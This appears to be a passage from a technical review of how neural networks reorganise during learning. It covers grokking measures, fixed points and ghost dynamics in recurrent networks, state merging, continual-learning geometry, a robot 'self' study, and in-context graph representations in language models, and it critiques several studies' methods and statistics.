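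Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the time left until generalisation from the current entropy. It explained 54% of the variance. When they predicted each run from the other nine, the average error was about 3%, but that figure is for predictions made one step before generalisation. They also report a warning time of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the error first falls below 20%. A researcher watching a new run could not tell when this had happened, and the local learning coefficient has a similar limit.

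### What is sudden and what is gradual

Whether grokking counts as sudden depends on the measure. The first five rows of the table describe Nanda and colleagues' transformer, and the last two come from the later studies.

| Measure | Before the jump in test accuracy | During the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Rises over thousands of epochs | Levels off |
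| Restricted loss | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Concentration of the weights on a few frequencies | Changes little | Rises sharply |
| Critical dimension on unseen inputs | 5–50% of its total fall | Continues to fall |
| Spectral entropy | Falls slowly | Usually falls faster shortly before 99% accuracy, then slowly again |

The general solution grows gradually. Restricted and excluded loss are the best evidence for this, because interventions tied them to a mechanism that the network uses. Some of the internal change is also sudden. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights quickly shrank and concentrated on a few frequencies as the test loss fell.

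Researchers can measure critical dimension and spectral entropy without knowing how the network solves the task, but a fall in either is harder to interpret. Memorisation can lower the critical dimension on training inputs, and spectral entropy can collapse in a network that never generalises. Control runs with shuffled answers would help to identify these effects, because any fall that also appeared in them would reflect memorisation or weight decay.

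## Abrupt change in the dynamics of recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the hidden state moves as the sequence goes on, and it can keep moving after the input stops. What the network computes depends on where the hidden state goes and how fast, which a similarity score between two clouds of points does not measure. Researchers therefore study the update rule itself. If x is the hidden state and there is no input, they write the rule as

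dx/dt = f(x),

where f gives the direction and speed of movement from every possible state.

A fixed point is a state where f(x) = 0, so the network stays there. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach. Attractors can store memories because small disturbances die away. Two attracting fixed points are enough to remember a yes or a no. A network could remember any number between 0 and 2 with a line attractor, which is a continuous line of fixed points, one for each value. At a slow point, the speed has a local minimum above zero, so the hidden state stays nearby for a while and then moves away.

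### Finding where the hidden state slows down

The usual method holds the weights constant and searches for hidden states that minimise the squared speed, ‖f(x)‖². In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) ran a network on 100 test trials, picked 500 of the hidden states it passed through, and took 1,000 steps of gradient descent from each.

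The researcher then computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f, at each point the search finds. Its eigenvalues determine whether small displacements shrink or grow. A fixed point attracts from every direction if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and it repels along any direction whose eigenvalue has a positive real part. For a network that updates in separate steps, f(x) is the change per step, and a fixed point attracts if the eigenvalues of the update rule's Jacobian are all smaller than 1 in magnitude.

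The search finds only points that it can reach from its starting states. It also stops once the speed is very small, so it cannot reliably distinguish a fixed point from a slow one. Many researchers have explained sudden learning by bifurcations, which are qualitative changes in the dynamics, such as the appearance of a fixed point or a change in its stability. The distinction matters for these explanations because a slow region can grow without a bifurcation.

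Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proposed that bifurcations may account for sudden jumps in the loss. They developed an algorithm that finds exact fixed points and cycles in networks with ReLU units. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tracked the fixed points for each input symbol through training. Accuracy improved slowly while two of these fixed points remained stable. However, one of the two typically changed only after accuracy had left its plateau, so its change cannot have started the improvement.

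### Restructuring with and without a fall in the loss

Haputhanthri and colleagues mainly studied a delayed addition task. At each of 40 steps, the network receives a random number between 0 and 1 and a marker that is 1 at two steps and 0 at the rest. At the end it must output the sum of the two marked numbers, with an allowed error of up to 0.04. If the marked numbers are 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the correct answer is 0.8. Both markers come in the first half of the trial, so the network has to hold the result for about 20 steps.

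One network with 40 units made little progress for 120 epochs, and then its accuracy rose abruptly. At about the same time, its slow points moved into a new arrangement within a few epochs. Later training only adjusted that arrangement.

In another network, the loss spiked briefly around epoch 800 and returned to its previous level, but a second arm of slow points had appeared. The loss first improved around epoch 2,500, when the slow points spread into a plane-like shape, and it stayed low afterwards. Haputhanthri and colleagues call the first event hidden restructuring and the second explicit restructuring.

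Both events also appeared in the weights. Each time, the singular values of the weight updates fluctuated sharply, and the weight matrix changed abruptly and did not change back. The spike at epoch 800 was therefore not a disturbance from which the network recovered.

The evidence for explicit restructuring is broader than the evidence for hidden restructuring. In 19 networks, the singular values differed significantly between the 100 epochs around the jump in the loss and a similar period 400 epochs later. That comparison does not measure how often hidden events occur, and the detailed evidence for them comes from one network. The comparison also includes only networks that learned the task, so it does not rule out similar instabilities in networks that learn nothing. The plots of slow points use axes derived from the network's activity at the end of training, so they would not show earlier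 structure in other directions.

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether slow dynamics help a network learn by penalising changes in the activity of half its units from one time step to the next. Networks with the penalty left the plateau sooner. On a pulse-counting task, 14 of 20 networks with strong initial connections learned with the penalty, and none of 20 learned without it in 30,000 epochs. This is good evidence that slow dynamics make these tasks easier to learn. But a memory task needs slow dynamics, so the penalty supplies part of the solution, much as strengthening the correct attention did for transformers on a loss plateau. Haputhanthri and colleagues expect that the penalty could hinder learning on tasks that need rapid changes in activity.

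### A memory without a line of fixed points

To find out whether the restructuring required a bifurcation, Haputhanthri and colleagues turned to rank-one networks, in which the recurrent weight matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Without input, the dynamics of such a network reduce to one number, κ:

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢ tanh(aᵢκ + hᵢ).

Here τ sets the time scale, N is the number of units, aᵢ and bᵢ are the entries of the column and row, and hᵢ is a constant input to unit i. The researcher can plot the speed against κ and count how many times it crosses zero, which is impossible in a network with 40 independent directions.

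Ninety-seven of 100 rank-one networks learned delayed addition. They stored the running sum as the value of κ, in a region between 0 and 2 where κ drifted at almost zero speed. The memory has to last for only one trial, so the networks don't need an exact line attractor. Each trial lasted 200 milliseconds, so an average drift of 0.0002 per millisecond would move the stored sum by 0.04, the largest error allowed.

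The speed curve can flatten close to zero without crossing it again. In about a fifth of the networks, Haputhanthri and colleagues found only one fixed point the whole time the flat region was growing, so no bifurcation had occurred. However, the average number of fixed points jumped when accuracy rose, so bifurcations often accompany this kind of learning but are not necessary for it.

The researchers checked the speed at 100 values of κ between −3 and 3, so they could have missed a pair of fixed points less than about 0.06 apart, which is a real possibility on a nearly flat curve. Such a pair would make little practical difference, because the network would hold the sum for long enough with or without them.

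### The ghost mechanism

A textbook equation shows how a network can wait without a fixed point:

dx/dt = m + x².

When m is negative, there are two fixed points, at −√(−m) and +√(−m). The first attracts and the second repels. As m rises to zero they meet and disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. When m is slightly positive, x can no longer stop anywhere, but it still moves very slowly near 0. The slow region left behind is a ghost. The time needed to pass through it is

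∫ dx/(m + x²) = π/√m,

taken over all x. For m = 0.01 the passage takes about 31 time units, of which 29 are spent between −1 and 1. For m = 0.0001 it takes about 314. A hundredfold reduction in m therefore makes the delay ten times as long, and the number of fixed points stays at zero.

*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to networks with many units. It defines a ghost as a slow point whose Jacobian has one zero eigenvalue and whose other eigenvalues all have negative real parts. Nearby trajectories then converge onto a single slow path, and motion along it approximately follows the textbook equation.

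They used the equation as a model of learning, with m as the only trainable parameter. The output must stay at 0 until time T and then be 1 until time 2T. The variable x starts at 0, halfway through the passage, and the output switches on when x escapes, at time π/(2√m). If the loss is the total time for which the output is wrong, then

loss = |T − π/(2√m)| if x escapes before 2T, and loss = T otherwise.

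The best value is m = π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025 for T = 100. Suppose training starts at ten times that value. The slope of the loss is proportional to 1/m^(3/2), so the loss is about 32 times as steep at the best value as at the start. With the learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ that Dinc and colleagues used in one run, the formula implies that the loss takes about 1,500 epochs to halve and only about 35 more to reach its minimum. In their simulation, the loss dropped suddenly at about epoch 1,500. There was no bifurcation, because m was positive throughout.

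The same steepness makes training unstable. At the best value of m, the slope reverses without first becoming small, so gradient descent overshoots and oscillates. If one step takes m below a quarter of that value, x does not escape before the trial ends. The output is then 0 throughout, and small changes in m do not affect it, so the gradient is zero. Dinc and colleagues call this region a no-learning zone. For T = 100, the model enters it at learning rates above about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. This critical rate varies inversely with the fifth power of the delay, or the fourth power if the loss is averaged over time.

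Dinc and colleagues tested several of these predictions in trained networks:

- A rank-one network learned the delay task suddenly as a ghost formed. It had exactly one fixed point after every epoch, so it learned without a bifurcation.
- At a higher learning rate, the same kind of network did undergo a saddle-node bifurcation. Its gradient fell almost to zero and it stopped learning.
- Networks without the rank-one restriction also failed above a critical learning rate, but on the delay task that rate was nearly 100 times higher.

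Dinc and colleagues also made the output switch less sharply from 0 to 1, which should restore a small gradient in the no-learning zone. Of 100 rank-one networks, 48 were stuck there after 6,000 epochs. This change allowed them to recover, which supports the proposed explanation of why they were stuck. In one stuck network that the researchers examined, most units were not close to their maximum or minimum activation, so saturation, the most common cause of vanishing gradients, did not apply.

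The predicted power law has less support. The experiments on trained networks varied the learning rate but did not systematically vary the delay, so they show that a critical rate exists without showing how it depends on T. The model also starts with a slow point, so it explains why adjusting a ghost can cause a sudden improvement, but not how the ghost first forms.

Ghosts and bifurcations can both contribute to learning in the same network. Dinc and colleagues trained a network to remember one of two cues and respond after a delay. At the first sudden drop in loss, a bifurcation produced two attractors, one for each answer, but the network responded too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed and delayed the responses.

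### Large gradients near a bifurcation

Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) explain in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* why learning can also be sudden when a bifurcation does occur. Suppose a small change in the weights pushes the hidden state by one unit at every step, and a fraction λ of any displacement remains at the next step. The displacements add up to 1 + λ + λ² + …, which approaches 2 if λ is 0.5 and 100 if λ is 0.99. If λ is 1, the total grows for as long as the sequence lasts. At several common bifurcations, λ reaches 1 along a single direction, so the effect of the weights on that direction comes to dominate the gradient.

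The part of the task that benefits from movement in this direction then improves quickly, while others may stall or get worse. Hazelden and Shea-Brown checked the gradient's concentration in networks with 32 units, for each of the five basic kinds of bifurcation. When a network had to learn a fixed point and a cycle together, their theory predicted which would improve and which would worsen near isolated bifurcations.

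Hazelden and Shea-Brown caution that this sensitivity can peak without an exact bifurcation. Displacements also fade slowly along a ghost, so a network that is only close to a bifurcation can produce similar gradients. A sudden drop in loss with large gradients is therefore not enough to identify a bifurcation, and researchers must also examine the fixed points.

### Merging histories that require the same future

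On tasks with discrete inputs, a network can often be described as a finite-state machine, which has a list of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. In the parity network that van Rossem and Saxe trained, each input string had its own hidden state at first, and these states later merged. The table shows which two-symbol histories can share a state.

| History | Correct answer now | After a further 0 | After a further 1 |
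|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Even | Even | Odd |
| 11 | Even | Even | Odd |
| 01 | Odd | Odd | Even |
| 10 | Odd | Odd | Even |

In the parity task, the histories 00 and 11 require the same answer now and after any continuation. For example, appending 101 gives 00101 and 11101, which both contain an even number of ones. The smallest machine for parity therefore puts 00 and 11 in one state and 01 and 10 in another. It needs only these two states, whereas a tree that gives each history of up to ten symbols its own state has 2,047, including the starting state.

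Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network of 100 units on all strings of up to ten symbols. They counted two hidden states as merged if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the representation. In all 103,460 merged pairs, both states required the same future answers, which would be true of only about half of randomly chosen pairs. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the merging was not a side effect of all the states moving closer together.

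Their explanation relies on the readout being continuous, so that nearby hidden states produce similar answers. If two histories require the same answer and the network gets only one of them right, moving the other hidden state towards it reduces the error. In their simplified model, two such states merge completely if

C < N × G^(q−p).

N is the number of continuations in the training data, p is the length of the shorter history, q is the length of the shortest continuation, and C depends on the network. One update initially multiplies the distance between two hidden states by G. When the initial weights are small, G is below 1, so longer histories merge more easily.

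The trained network merged the hidden states of different histories only when those histories exceeded a certain length. Short histories such as 00 and 11 may therefore keep separate states, even though the task does not require it. The network had many such redundant states, but combining the equivalent ones reduced it to the two-state machine.

The model may also explain why a tree forms first. The hidden states of longer histories depend on more applications of the update rule, so they should move faster during training. Two states that eventually merge can first drift apart because one moves faster. In the experiment, this happened more often when the histories differed more in length.

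The network generalises once enough states have merged that every further symbol leads to an existing state, so longer strings produce no new states. Merged states are close but not identical, and small differences could in principle grow over a long sequence, so it is important to test the network's behaviour directly. Its loss stayed near zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. During training, the loss on longer strings dropped at the same time for every length tested.

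Accuracy on strings of 100 symbols also changed sharply with the training set-up. Networks with too little data or initial weights that were too large fitted every training string but scored 50% on the 100-symbol strings, no better than chance. With enough data and small enough initial weights, accuracy jumped to 100%. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar merging on other tasks, defined by randomly generated machines with up to seven states.

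The evidence from transformers is weaker. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, but the hidden states showed no clear merging. The count also depended heavily on the distance threshold, since a much larger threshold made all the patterns count as one state and a much smaller one made each pattern count as its own.

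## Learning a further task: what moves and what stays

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. A network that has already learned one task may need only a new readout for the next. Otherwise, it may add directions to its hidden state, as when (3 × colour, 0) becomes (3 × colour, 1 × shape), or replace the old ones, as when a state that encoded only colour comes to encode only shape. Crosscoders could distinguish these cases feature by feature, but the studies below mostly use simpler measures.

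How much a new task disturbs an old one depends partly on the angle between their hidden states. Suppose the readout computes y = w·h, and the network makes an error e on an input from the new task, B, with hidden state h_B. One training step with learning rate η then changes w by −ηe h_B. For an input from the old task, A, with hidden state h_A, the answer changes by

−ηe (h_B · h_A).

The change is zero if the two states are at right angles. If they are 60 degrees apart, it is half as large as it would be if they pointed the same way.

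### Principal angles between two tasks

A task usually uses several directions, so a single angle cannot describe how two tasks overlap. Researchers therefore take the main principal components of the hidden states for each task, which span a subspace, and compute the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair. If the columns of U_A and U_B are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, and σᵢ are the singular values of U_AᵀU_B, then

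θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

For example, suppose task A uses the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and task B uses the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87). The matrix U_AᵀU_B has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share one direction, but their other directions are 60 degrees apart. Reporting only the smallest angle would miss this difference.

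Rotating the whole cloud, relabelling the units or rescaling all activations leaves these angles unchanged. The angles also do not depend on each task's average hidden state, because principal component analysis subtracts it. Two tasks at 90 degrees can therefore still interfere if their average states point in similar directions.

### Forgetting in an A–B–A sequence

In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on task A, then on task B, and retested them on A. A fuller workshop paper, *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026), has the same design and much of the same text. The two are evidently versions of one study, so their agreement is not a replication.

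In each task, the network learns where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. A plant's winter position is its summer position plus a fixed angle, which is the task's rule. Task B has six new plants, and its rule is either the same as task A's, slightly different ("near"), or very different ("far").

Transfer is the effect of earlier learning on the start of a new task. Korte and colleagues define it as accuracy on the first six winter trials of task B minus accuracy on the last six winter trials of task A. The result is usually negative, and values closer to zero mean better transfer.

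Interference is the damage that new learning does to an old task. To measure it, the researchers take the network's winter position for each plant during the retest and subtract its summer position for the same plant. The difference is the rule the network is in effect applying. They then fit a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to these differences, one centred on each task's rule, and use task B's share of the mixture as the measure of interference. The mixture has no category for answers that follow neither rule, so random answers could also raise that share.

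The task itself predicts what the angles might look like. For a plant at angle x in summer and a rule r, the correct output is

(cos x, sin x, cos(x + r), sin(x + r)).

For a fixed rule, all these outputs lie in one plane of a four-dimensional space. If two rules differ by an angle Δ, U_AᵀU_B is cos(Δ/2) times a rotation, so both principal angles between their planes are Δ/2. Rules 30 degrees apart give planes 15 degrees apart, and opposite rules give planes at right angles. A network whose hidden states had the same geometry as its outputs would therefore place similar tasks closer together than dissimilar ones.

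Korte and colleagues compared a single network of 50 recurrent units with a modular one, in which 25 units received only task A's inputs and the other 25 only task B's. They multiplied the initial weights by a factor γ between 0.001 and 2 and trained about 3,050 networks in all. The effective dimension of the hidden states, which cannot exceed 11 with 12 inputs, was high when the initial weights were large and low when they were small.

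The single and modular networks performed similarly with large initial weights. With small ones, the single network forgot much more of task A, and its accuracy on the retest fell most in the far condition. The gradient calculation above suggests why. Large random weights give each plant a nearly random hidden state, and the cosine between two random directions in 50 dimensions is typically about 0.14 in magnitude, so training on one plant barely affects the others. When the initial weights are small, training determines most of how the hidden states are arranged, and the plants of both tasks end up sharing a few directions.

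The evidence about the angles is less reliable. Korte and colleagues report that, with small initial weights, the angle between the two tasks in the modular network was small when the tasks shared a rule, intermediate in the near condition and largest in the far condition. The pattern was weaker in the single network. They plot the angles but do not give them in degrees, and they do not test whether networks with larger angles forgot less. They also call the plotted value the largest principal angle in the main text but the smallest in the appendix of the fuller version.

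A more serious problem is that the modular network, as described, cannot produce graded angles. Its recurrent units have no biases, their state resets between trials, and the idle module receives only zeros, so the idle module's activations stay at zero. Task A's hidden states therefore occupy one set of 25 units and task B's the other, so every principal angle is 90 degrees whatever the rules are. One possible explanation is that the analysis did not group the inputs by task. The main text describes grouping them by "feature", a word it otherwise uses for the season.

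The same wiring explains why the modular network forgets so little. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation it carries. During training on task B, the weights into, within and out of task A's module carry no activation, so they don't change. Of the parameters task A uses, only the constant terms in the shared readout can change. The modular network's low interference is therefore not evidence that a learned arrangement of subspaces protects old tasks. When Korte and colleagues sent every input to both modules, the protection weakened. Forgetting in the single network depended on the size of its initial weights, which is a more informative result.

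### Matching units before and after a change of behaviour

In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for parts of a network that stay the same while its task changes. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to turn on the spot ("wiggle"), then to hop ("bob"), and repeated this cycle 50 times. At each switch, they changed the reward but kept the weights of the network that controls the joints.

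To compare the network before and after a switch, the researchers recorded every hidden unit's activity on the same set of sensor readings. They then paired old units with new ones using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose old unit 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to new units 1 and 2, and old unit 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing the most similar units first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs old unit 1 with new unit 2 and old unit 2 with new unit 1, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65.

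Within each layer, they linked two units if the cosine similarity of their activities had an absolute value of at least 0.7. They called the largest connected group the "self" and grouped all other active units together as "task" units. To score a unit's persistence, they measured how similar its activity was before and after the switch, did the same for its list of co-activations with every other unit, and averaged the two similarities.

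In ten runs with different seeds, the largest group grew to about 80 of the 150 units in the first layer and about 30 in the second. On average, its units changed 16.9 percentage points less at a switch than the task units did. In eight control runs that only practised walking, the largest group stayed small, and its units were about as persistent as the others in the first layer and modestly more persistent in the second. A six-legged robot and a robotic arm showed the same separation between self and task units.

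Part of the separation may come from the measure itself. Suppose a unit belongs to a group of 80, with co-activations of 0.8 inside the group and random values of about 0.1 in size outside it. If the random values change completely at a switch, the unit's co-activations before and after still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. For a unit in a group of five, the same change lowers the similarity to about 0.69. Because this similarity makes up half of the persistence score, the larger group would score 15 percentage points higher from this effect alone. The control runs do not rule this out, because their largest groups are small.

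The matching step adds to the problem, because a unit in a large group of similar units has many possible partners and the algorithm can find it a good match even if its own activity has changed. The units do not need matching, since the network keeps its weights at each switch and their identities are fixed. Comparing each unit with itself, and defining the groups on different sensor readings from those used to score them, would remove much of the advantage that units in large groups have.

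### The robot study's statistics

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues tested the separation on 916 transitions between behaviours and found a mean of 16.921 points, with a standard deviation of 3.093. Treating the transitions as independent gives a standard error of 3.093/√916 = 0.102, a z-score of about 166 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶. They acknowledge that transitions within a run are not fully independent and describe this p-value as a measure of consistency.

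In the worst case, all the transitions in a run carry no more information than one, which leaves ten observations. The standard error is then 3.093/√10 = 0.98, and the mean is still 17 standard errors above zero, so the claim that the two groups of units score differently holds despite the dependence. The evidence is much weaker in the second test, of whether the separation exceeds 15 points. The z-score of 18.8 falls to a t-statistic of about 2, with a one-sided p-value near 0.04.

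Neither test compares the robots that switched behaviours with those that only walked, although the abstract claims greater stability "compared to the control". Shuffling the labels of the ten switching runs and eight walking runs would test that claim directly. There are 43,758 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value could be as low as 0.00002.

They also intervened on the network as it moved to a new behaviour. Freezing the incoming weights of self units left the robot with slightly higher rewards than freezing equally many task units, with a median advantage of 1.6% over 594 matched pairs. Resetting self units did more damage than resetting task units, but the median difference was only 0.6%, over 504 pairs. The differences were in the expected direction in 92.7% of bootstrap resamples for freezing and 91.3% for resetting, equivalent to one-sided p-values of roughly 0.07 and 0.09. A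 rank-based version gave more than 99% for both. The pairs share training runs, so all these figures probably overstate the certainty. Freezing units that change little anyway should reduce rewards only slightly, so the resetting experiment is the more useful of the two.

"Shared subnetwork" describes the present evidence better than "self". Jhunjhunwala and colleagues use "self" to mean whatever persists while the same body does different things, and they make no claim about consciousness. But besides the body, the three behaviours share the ground, the physics, the format of the sensor readings and the need to coordinate the joints. General-purpose features for processing these inputs would also persist, and would help with each new behaviour. To test whether the subnetwork represents the body, researchers could change the robot's leg length while keeping its behaviour the same, and check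 whether the subnetwork's units reorganise more than the others.

### Context in fine-tuned language models

Language models can learn a further task through fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies a task with a hidden context. The model reads a record of trials, each with one of four made-up words, a choice of left or right, and a reward. From time to time, the correct choice reverses for all four words without warning. A model that tracks the context can switch all four answers after a trial with any one word shows the reversal, while a model that learns each word separately needs a trial with each of the four.

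The study used two measures of whether the hidden states encode the context in the same way across conditions. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to distinguish the contexts in some conditions and tested on others. The parallelism score is the average cosine between the vectors from one context to the other in different conditions.

The colour-and-shape example shows what these measures add to a probe. Here colour is the context and shape is the condition. In the state (2 × colour, 0.5 × shape), the step from blue to red is (4, 0) for both squares and circles, so the parallelism score is 1, and a classifier trained on squares also works on circles. If each of the four inputs instead activates its own unit, a probe trained on all four still separates red from blue perfectly. But the step is (1, 0, −1, 0) for squares and (0, 1, 0, −1) for circles,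 so the parallelism score is 0, and a classifier trained on squares performs at chance on circles.

Zeng and Wang used eight conditions, four in each context. They trained the classifier on three conditions from each context, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the results over all 16 choices. For parallelism, they tried all 24 ways of pairing the conditions across contexts and kept the highest score, which pushes the result above zero even for random arrangements.

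They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on new sequences of the same task, with different made-up words.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the model inferred the context | 16.2% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on the first trial that requires inference | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier for context | 0.750 | 0.869 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.591 | 0.666 |
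| Parallelism score | 0.481 | 0.638 |

The context became easier to decode and more consistently encoded, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Ordinary classifier accuracy rose more than cross-condition generalisation, widening the gap between them from 0.159 to 0.203, so the rise in parallelism is the better evidence that the encoding became more abstract. The significance tests treat sessions as independent even though many come from the same model, so the p-values are probably too small.

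In a separate experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models only to make the steps between conditions parallel, with no text-prediction loss. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Applying this training to the upper layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by 0.206, while applying it to the lower layers produced a non-significant increase of 0.048. Few studies of reorganisation intervene during learning, as this one does. But the training grouped the hidden states by the true context, reward and correct response, so the models also received information about the answers. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to make the contexts separable without making the steps parallel.

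### Clusters of tasks

Training can also cluster hidden states by the task each input calls for. Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained a six-layer transformer from random weights on 50 artificial tasks. Each input paired an instruction with a single token to transform, and each task's instruction had about 152 different wordings on average. As training progressed, a standard clustering algorithm recovered the tasks from the hidden states more accurately, including for unseen instructions. Some instructions for different tasks differed by only one word, so similar wording alone cannot explain the clusters.

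This experiment covers initial training, but a second one tested whether the clusters help with later learning. Wu and Varshney first trained a network to name the task each instruction belonged to, without showing it how to perform any of the tasks. When they taught it to perform them, it learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a network that had only learned to predict the instructions' text. This suggests the network reused the earlier arrangement, though it could also have benefited from the task labels in some other way.

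In trained language models, the clusters do not depend on instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clustering score was 0.887 for GPT-J and 0.907 for an instruction-tuned version. But these scores cover only three broad categories (knowledge, linguistics and translation), which may differ in vocabulary as well as task.

### Reasoning models: the starting state and the path

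Developers often give a language model further training, called post-training, to improve its reasoning. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether post-training improves the hidden state the model forms when it reads a question or the way that state changes as the model writes its answer. They compared the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with six related post-trained models on logic puzzles, mathematics problems and a test of factual accuracy.

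A probe was trained to predict the correct answer from the model's final-layer hidden state before the model wrote anything. In 13 of 16 tests, the probe's accuracy on even the best of the six models was less than 5 points higher than on the base model. The main exceptions were the two mathematics tests, with gains of 10.75 and 12.05 points. The accuracy of written answers improved far more, by 11 to 54 points.

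The contrast is somewhat weaker than it appears from these figures. In four of the tests, the probe already scored 100% on the base model, so it could not improve. The accuracy of the written answers also rose by up to 32 points on the factual test, which requires little reasoning, so some of the gain may come from following the answer format better. Probes on a model with random weights mostly scored close to chance, but they scored 55% and 57% on two multiple-choice logic tests where guessing would score 25%.

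Post-training added little readable information about the answer at the start. As the colour-and-shape example showed, a stable probe score doesn't show how much the hidden states moved.

Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden states shifted continuously during reasoning, while on the factual test their quality stayed fairly stable. Post-trained models reached final states from which a probe could predict the answer more accurately. The correctness of the written answer correlated strongly with the final state and only weakly with the initial one. In counterfactual experiments, they found that the meaning of the generated text was the main cause of the shift, and that extra computation and differences in weights played little part. If that is right, post-training works largely by changing what the model writes, which then shifts the hidden state. However, a probe at the end may partly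 be reading an answer already in the text, so its accuracy does not show that the model had worked out the answer before writing it.

### Which results allow for ordinary drift

Two of the five studies include runs that help to separate the effect of the new task from ordinary drift.

| Study | Closest control for drift | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Korte and colleagues | Networks that learned new plants under the old rule | How far task A's hidden states moved, because the angles come only from after task B |
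| Jhunjhunwala and colleagues | Runs that practised one behaviour for as many phases | Whether the difference between conditions survives a correction for group size |
| Zeng and Wang | None | Whether fine-tuning on similar text without a hidden context has the same effect |
| Wu and Varshney | None | Whether clusters also form when instructions do not determine the task |
| Zhang and colleagues | None; the random-weights test checks only the probe | Whether unrelated post-training changes the states as much |

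The fine-tuning study lacks a control that would be simple to run. Researchers could fine-tune the same models on the same words and rewards but reverse the correct choice for each word independently, so that no shared context exists. If parallelism rose just as much, the original increase would reflect familiarity with the trial format.

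## Reorganisation within a prompt, without any change of weights

A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so drift in the weights cannot explain a change in its hidden states. But the hidden state at each token depends on all the text before it, so the hidden states would drift along a prompt even if it contained no pattern to learn. Claims about learning from a prompt therefore need the same four checks as claims about training, with control prompts in place of control runs.

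Much of the evidence comes from Park and colleagues' graph-tracing task, in which Llama-3.1-8B reads a random walk over a grid of unrelated words. At each prompt length, they averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. The grid appeared in the upper layers, while the lower layers kept more of the words' usual meanings. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on nearly opposite sides in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

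### Dirichlet energy

To measure the match between hidden states and graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the graph is a path A–B–C and each hidden state is a single number. If A, B and C are at positions 0, 2 and 1, the squared distances along the two edges are 4 and 1. The sum counts each edge in both directions, so the energy is 10. If A, B and C are instead at 0, 1 and 2, both squared distances are 1 and the energy is 4.

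Halving all the distances in the second arrangement lowers the energy from 4 to 1, although no words have swapped places. The energy therefore needs normalising, for instance by dividing it by the sum of squared distances from the mean position. That sum is 2 for the first two arrangements and 0.5 for the halved one, which gives normalised energies of 5, 2 and 2. The lowest normalised energy possible for this path is 2. The ratio is undefined if all three words are in the same place. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with centred and rescaled hidden states and found similar but noisier curves.

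If hidden states minimise the energy while keeping some spread along several directions, plotting them along their principal components provably produces a drawing of the graph. The model's first two components had a cosine similarity with the predicted ones of about 0.95 on the grid and about 0.75 on a honeycomb-shaped graph.

### Accuracy, memorisation and the break in the curve

As the prompt grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. Park and colleagues saw the same order in several Llama and Gemma 2 models and infer that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The timing alone is weak evidence for that, as it was when Billa found that dimension reached its minimum before networks learned hard tasks. A control prompt with the same words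 in random order would show how much the energy falls without the structure.

They also considered whether the model might simply memorise each word's neighbours. If it always succeeds on a word that it has seen at least once, or at least twice, its expected accuracy after l words from a graph of n words is

p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l,  p₂ = p₁ − (l/n) × ((n − 1)/n)^(l−1).

For a ring of 50 words, these formulas give 64% and 26% after 50 words. The model's accuracy followed neither curve on this ring or on a grid of 25 words. It rose slowly at first and then faster. Park and colleagues located this change by fitting two straight lines to accuracy against the logarithm of prompt length. The change occurred at longer prompts for larger graphs, consistent with a power law.

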